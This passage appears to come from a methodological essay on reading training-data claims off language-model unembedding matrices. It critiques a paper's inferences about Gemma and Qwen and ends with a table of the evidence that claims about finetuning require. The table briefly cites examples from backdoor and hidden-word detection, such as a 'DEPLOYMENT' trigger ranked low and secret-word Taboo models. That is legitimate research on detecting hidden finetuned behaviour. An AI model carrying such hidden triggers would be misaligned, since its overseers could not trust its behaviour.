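All of these checks compare a finetuned model with an earlier model or with its siblings. Pretraining starts from random weights, so there is no earlier trained model to subtract, and nobody trains 19 large models from scratch as controls. Almost any pretraining dataset includes some text about cake, so the interesting claims are about how much it includes.

Miyashita (2026), in *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, makes claims of this kind from the unembedding matrix alone, without running the model. The method splits the matrix into a sum of simple parts:

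$$W_U = \sum_i \sigma_i\,u_i v_i^\top$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction in activation space, $u_i$ gives every token a score for that direction, and $\sigma_i$ measures how large the part is. Miyashita lists the 20 tokens with the highest scores for each of the 30 largest parts. The coherence score is the average cosine similarity between the rows of $W_U$ for those tokens.

In Gemma-2-2B, the most coherent list has a coherence score of 0.88 and consists of English words spelt with the long s (ſ) that printers used before the nineteenth century, such as "itſelf" and "Houſe". Miyashita infers that the pretraining data includes many digitised historical documents. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most coherent lists contain Korean characters, and Miyashita infers that the pretraining data includes a large volume of Korean text. Some of Qwen's other lists contain vocabulary that Miyashita withholds as ethically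 inappropriate to publish.

The claim about old books is plausible, but the matrix adds little evidence for it. "Itſelf" probably wouldn't have its own token unless the word was fairly common in the text Google used to build the vocabulary, and anyone can find that token by looking through the vocabulary. The vocabulary doesn't show whether the model then trained on that text, because developers may build the vocabulary from one collection and train on another.

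Miyashita discusses this mismatch in connection with glitch tokens, which are in the vocabulary but rare or absent in the training text and can make a model behave erratically. The paper's analysis of GPT-OSS-120B found a cluster of Chinese gambling and lottery spam among the tokens that looked least used. The text used to build the vocabulary evidently contained spam, but the model seems to have seen little of it in training. An unpleasant word in the vocabulary is therefore poor evidence that the model trained on unpleasant text.

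Coherence doesn't settle the matter, because neglect can produce it as well. In ordinary training, one step changes a token's row $w_v$ by

$$-\eta\,\big(p(v)-y_v\big)\,\tilde h$$

where $\eta$ is the step size, $\tilde h$ is the normalised final activation, $p(v)$ is the token's predicted probability, and $y_v$ is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a token that never comes next, every step pushes the row away from the current activation. All such tokens get pushed in much the same directions, so their rows can end up pointing the same way. Miyashita cites earlier work that found this pattern in unused tokens.

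The long-s words probably had at least some use in training, because unused tokens should have small scores in all the large parts of the matrix, and these words have some of the highest. But a high score can't simply measure how much text of that kind Gemma was trained on. Modern English must be far more common than eighteenth-century spelling in that data, yet it doesn't top the list.

The lists also show only one end of each part. Reversing the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$ leaves the matrix unchanged, so the software's arbitrary choice of sign determines which tokens get the highest scores. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode both ends of such directions, while Miyashita reads only one. The matrix doesn't show which end the model's activations usually point towards, so the listed tokens may be ones that the model almost never outputs.

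Miyashita treats the Korean lists as evidence of how much Korean text Qwen trained on, but later says that the tokeniser determines groupings by script. If it does, such groupings are weak evidence of the amount of training text.

The best-supported claim in the paper comes from a comparison between two models. The withheld vocabulary appears in both the base and the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen, with similar coherence scores. The later training therefore didn't introduce it, and didn't remove it from the matrix. This is the same reasoning as with a finetuned model and its base. It still doesn't show how often the vocabulary occurred in the pretraining text, and readers can't judge the words for themselves without running the analysis. (The paper also suggests that Google may have designed Gemma's training to make its output more controllable, but clearly labels this as speculation.)

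A developer could test the claim about old books by training two small models with the same vocabulary, one with the old books and one without. If the long-s words formed the same tight group in both, the grouping would not depend on how many old books a model was trained on. Until someone runs this test, lists like these are useful for deciding which parts of the data to ask a developer about.

### Claims and the evidence they need

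For the researcher, the readout is only one part of the evidence for any claim about training:

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A case where the readout alone would mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning made the model promote "cake" more | the same readout from the base model, and from a vector of zeros | a verbaliser that describes a zero vector |
| The change is particular to this model | readouts from many models finetuned in the same way on other subjects | "book" for Taboo models with other secret words |
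| The finetuning text was about cake | all of the above, and some evidence about the text itself, such as inputs that strongly activate the direction | "cat" from number sequences |
| The finetuning text contained the word "cake" | the text | secret words that never appear in the Taboo conversations |
| The finetuning text was not about cake | a high success rate on similar models whose data is known to be about cake | "DEPLOYMENT" in 811th place |
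| The model learned an unusual behaviour involving cake | a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers, and a test of the behaviour | "Musk" near the top for a harmless control |
| The pretraining text contained a lot about cake | the text, or models pretrained with and without it on the same vocabulary | long-s spellings at the top of Gemma's list |
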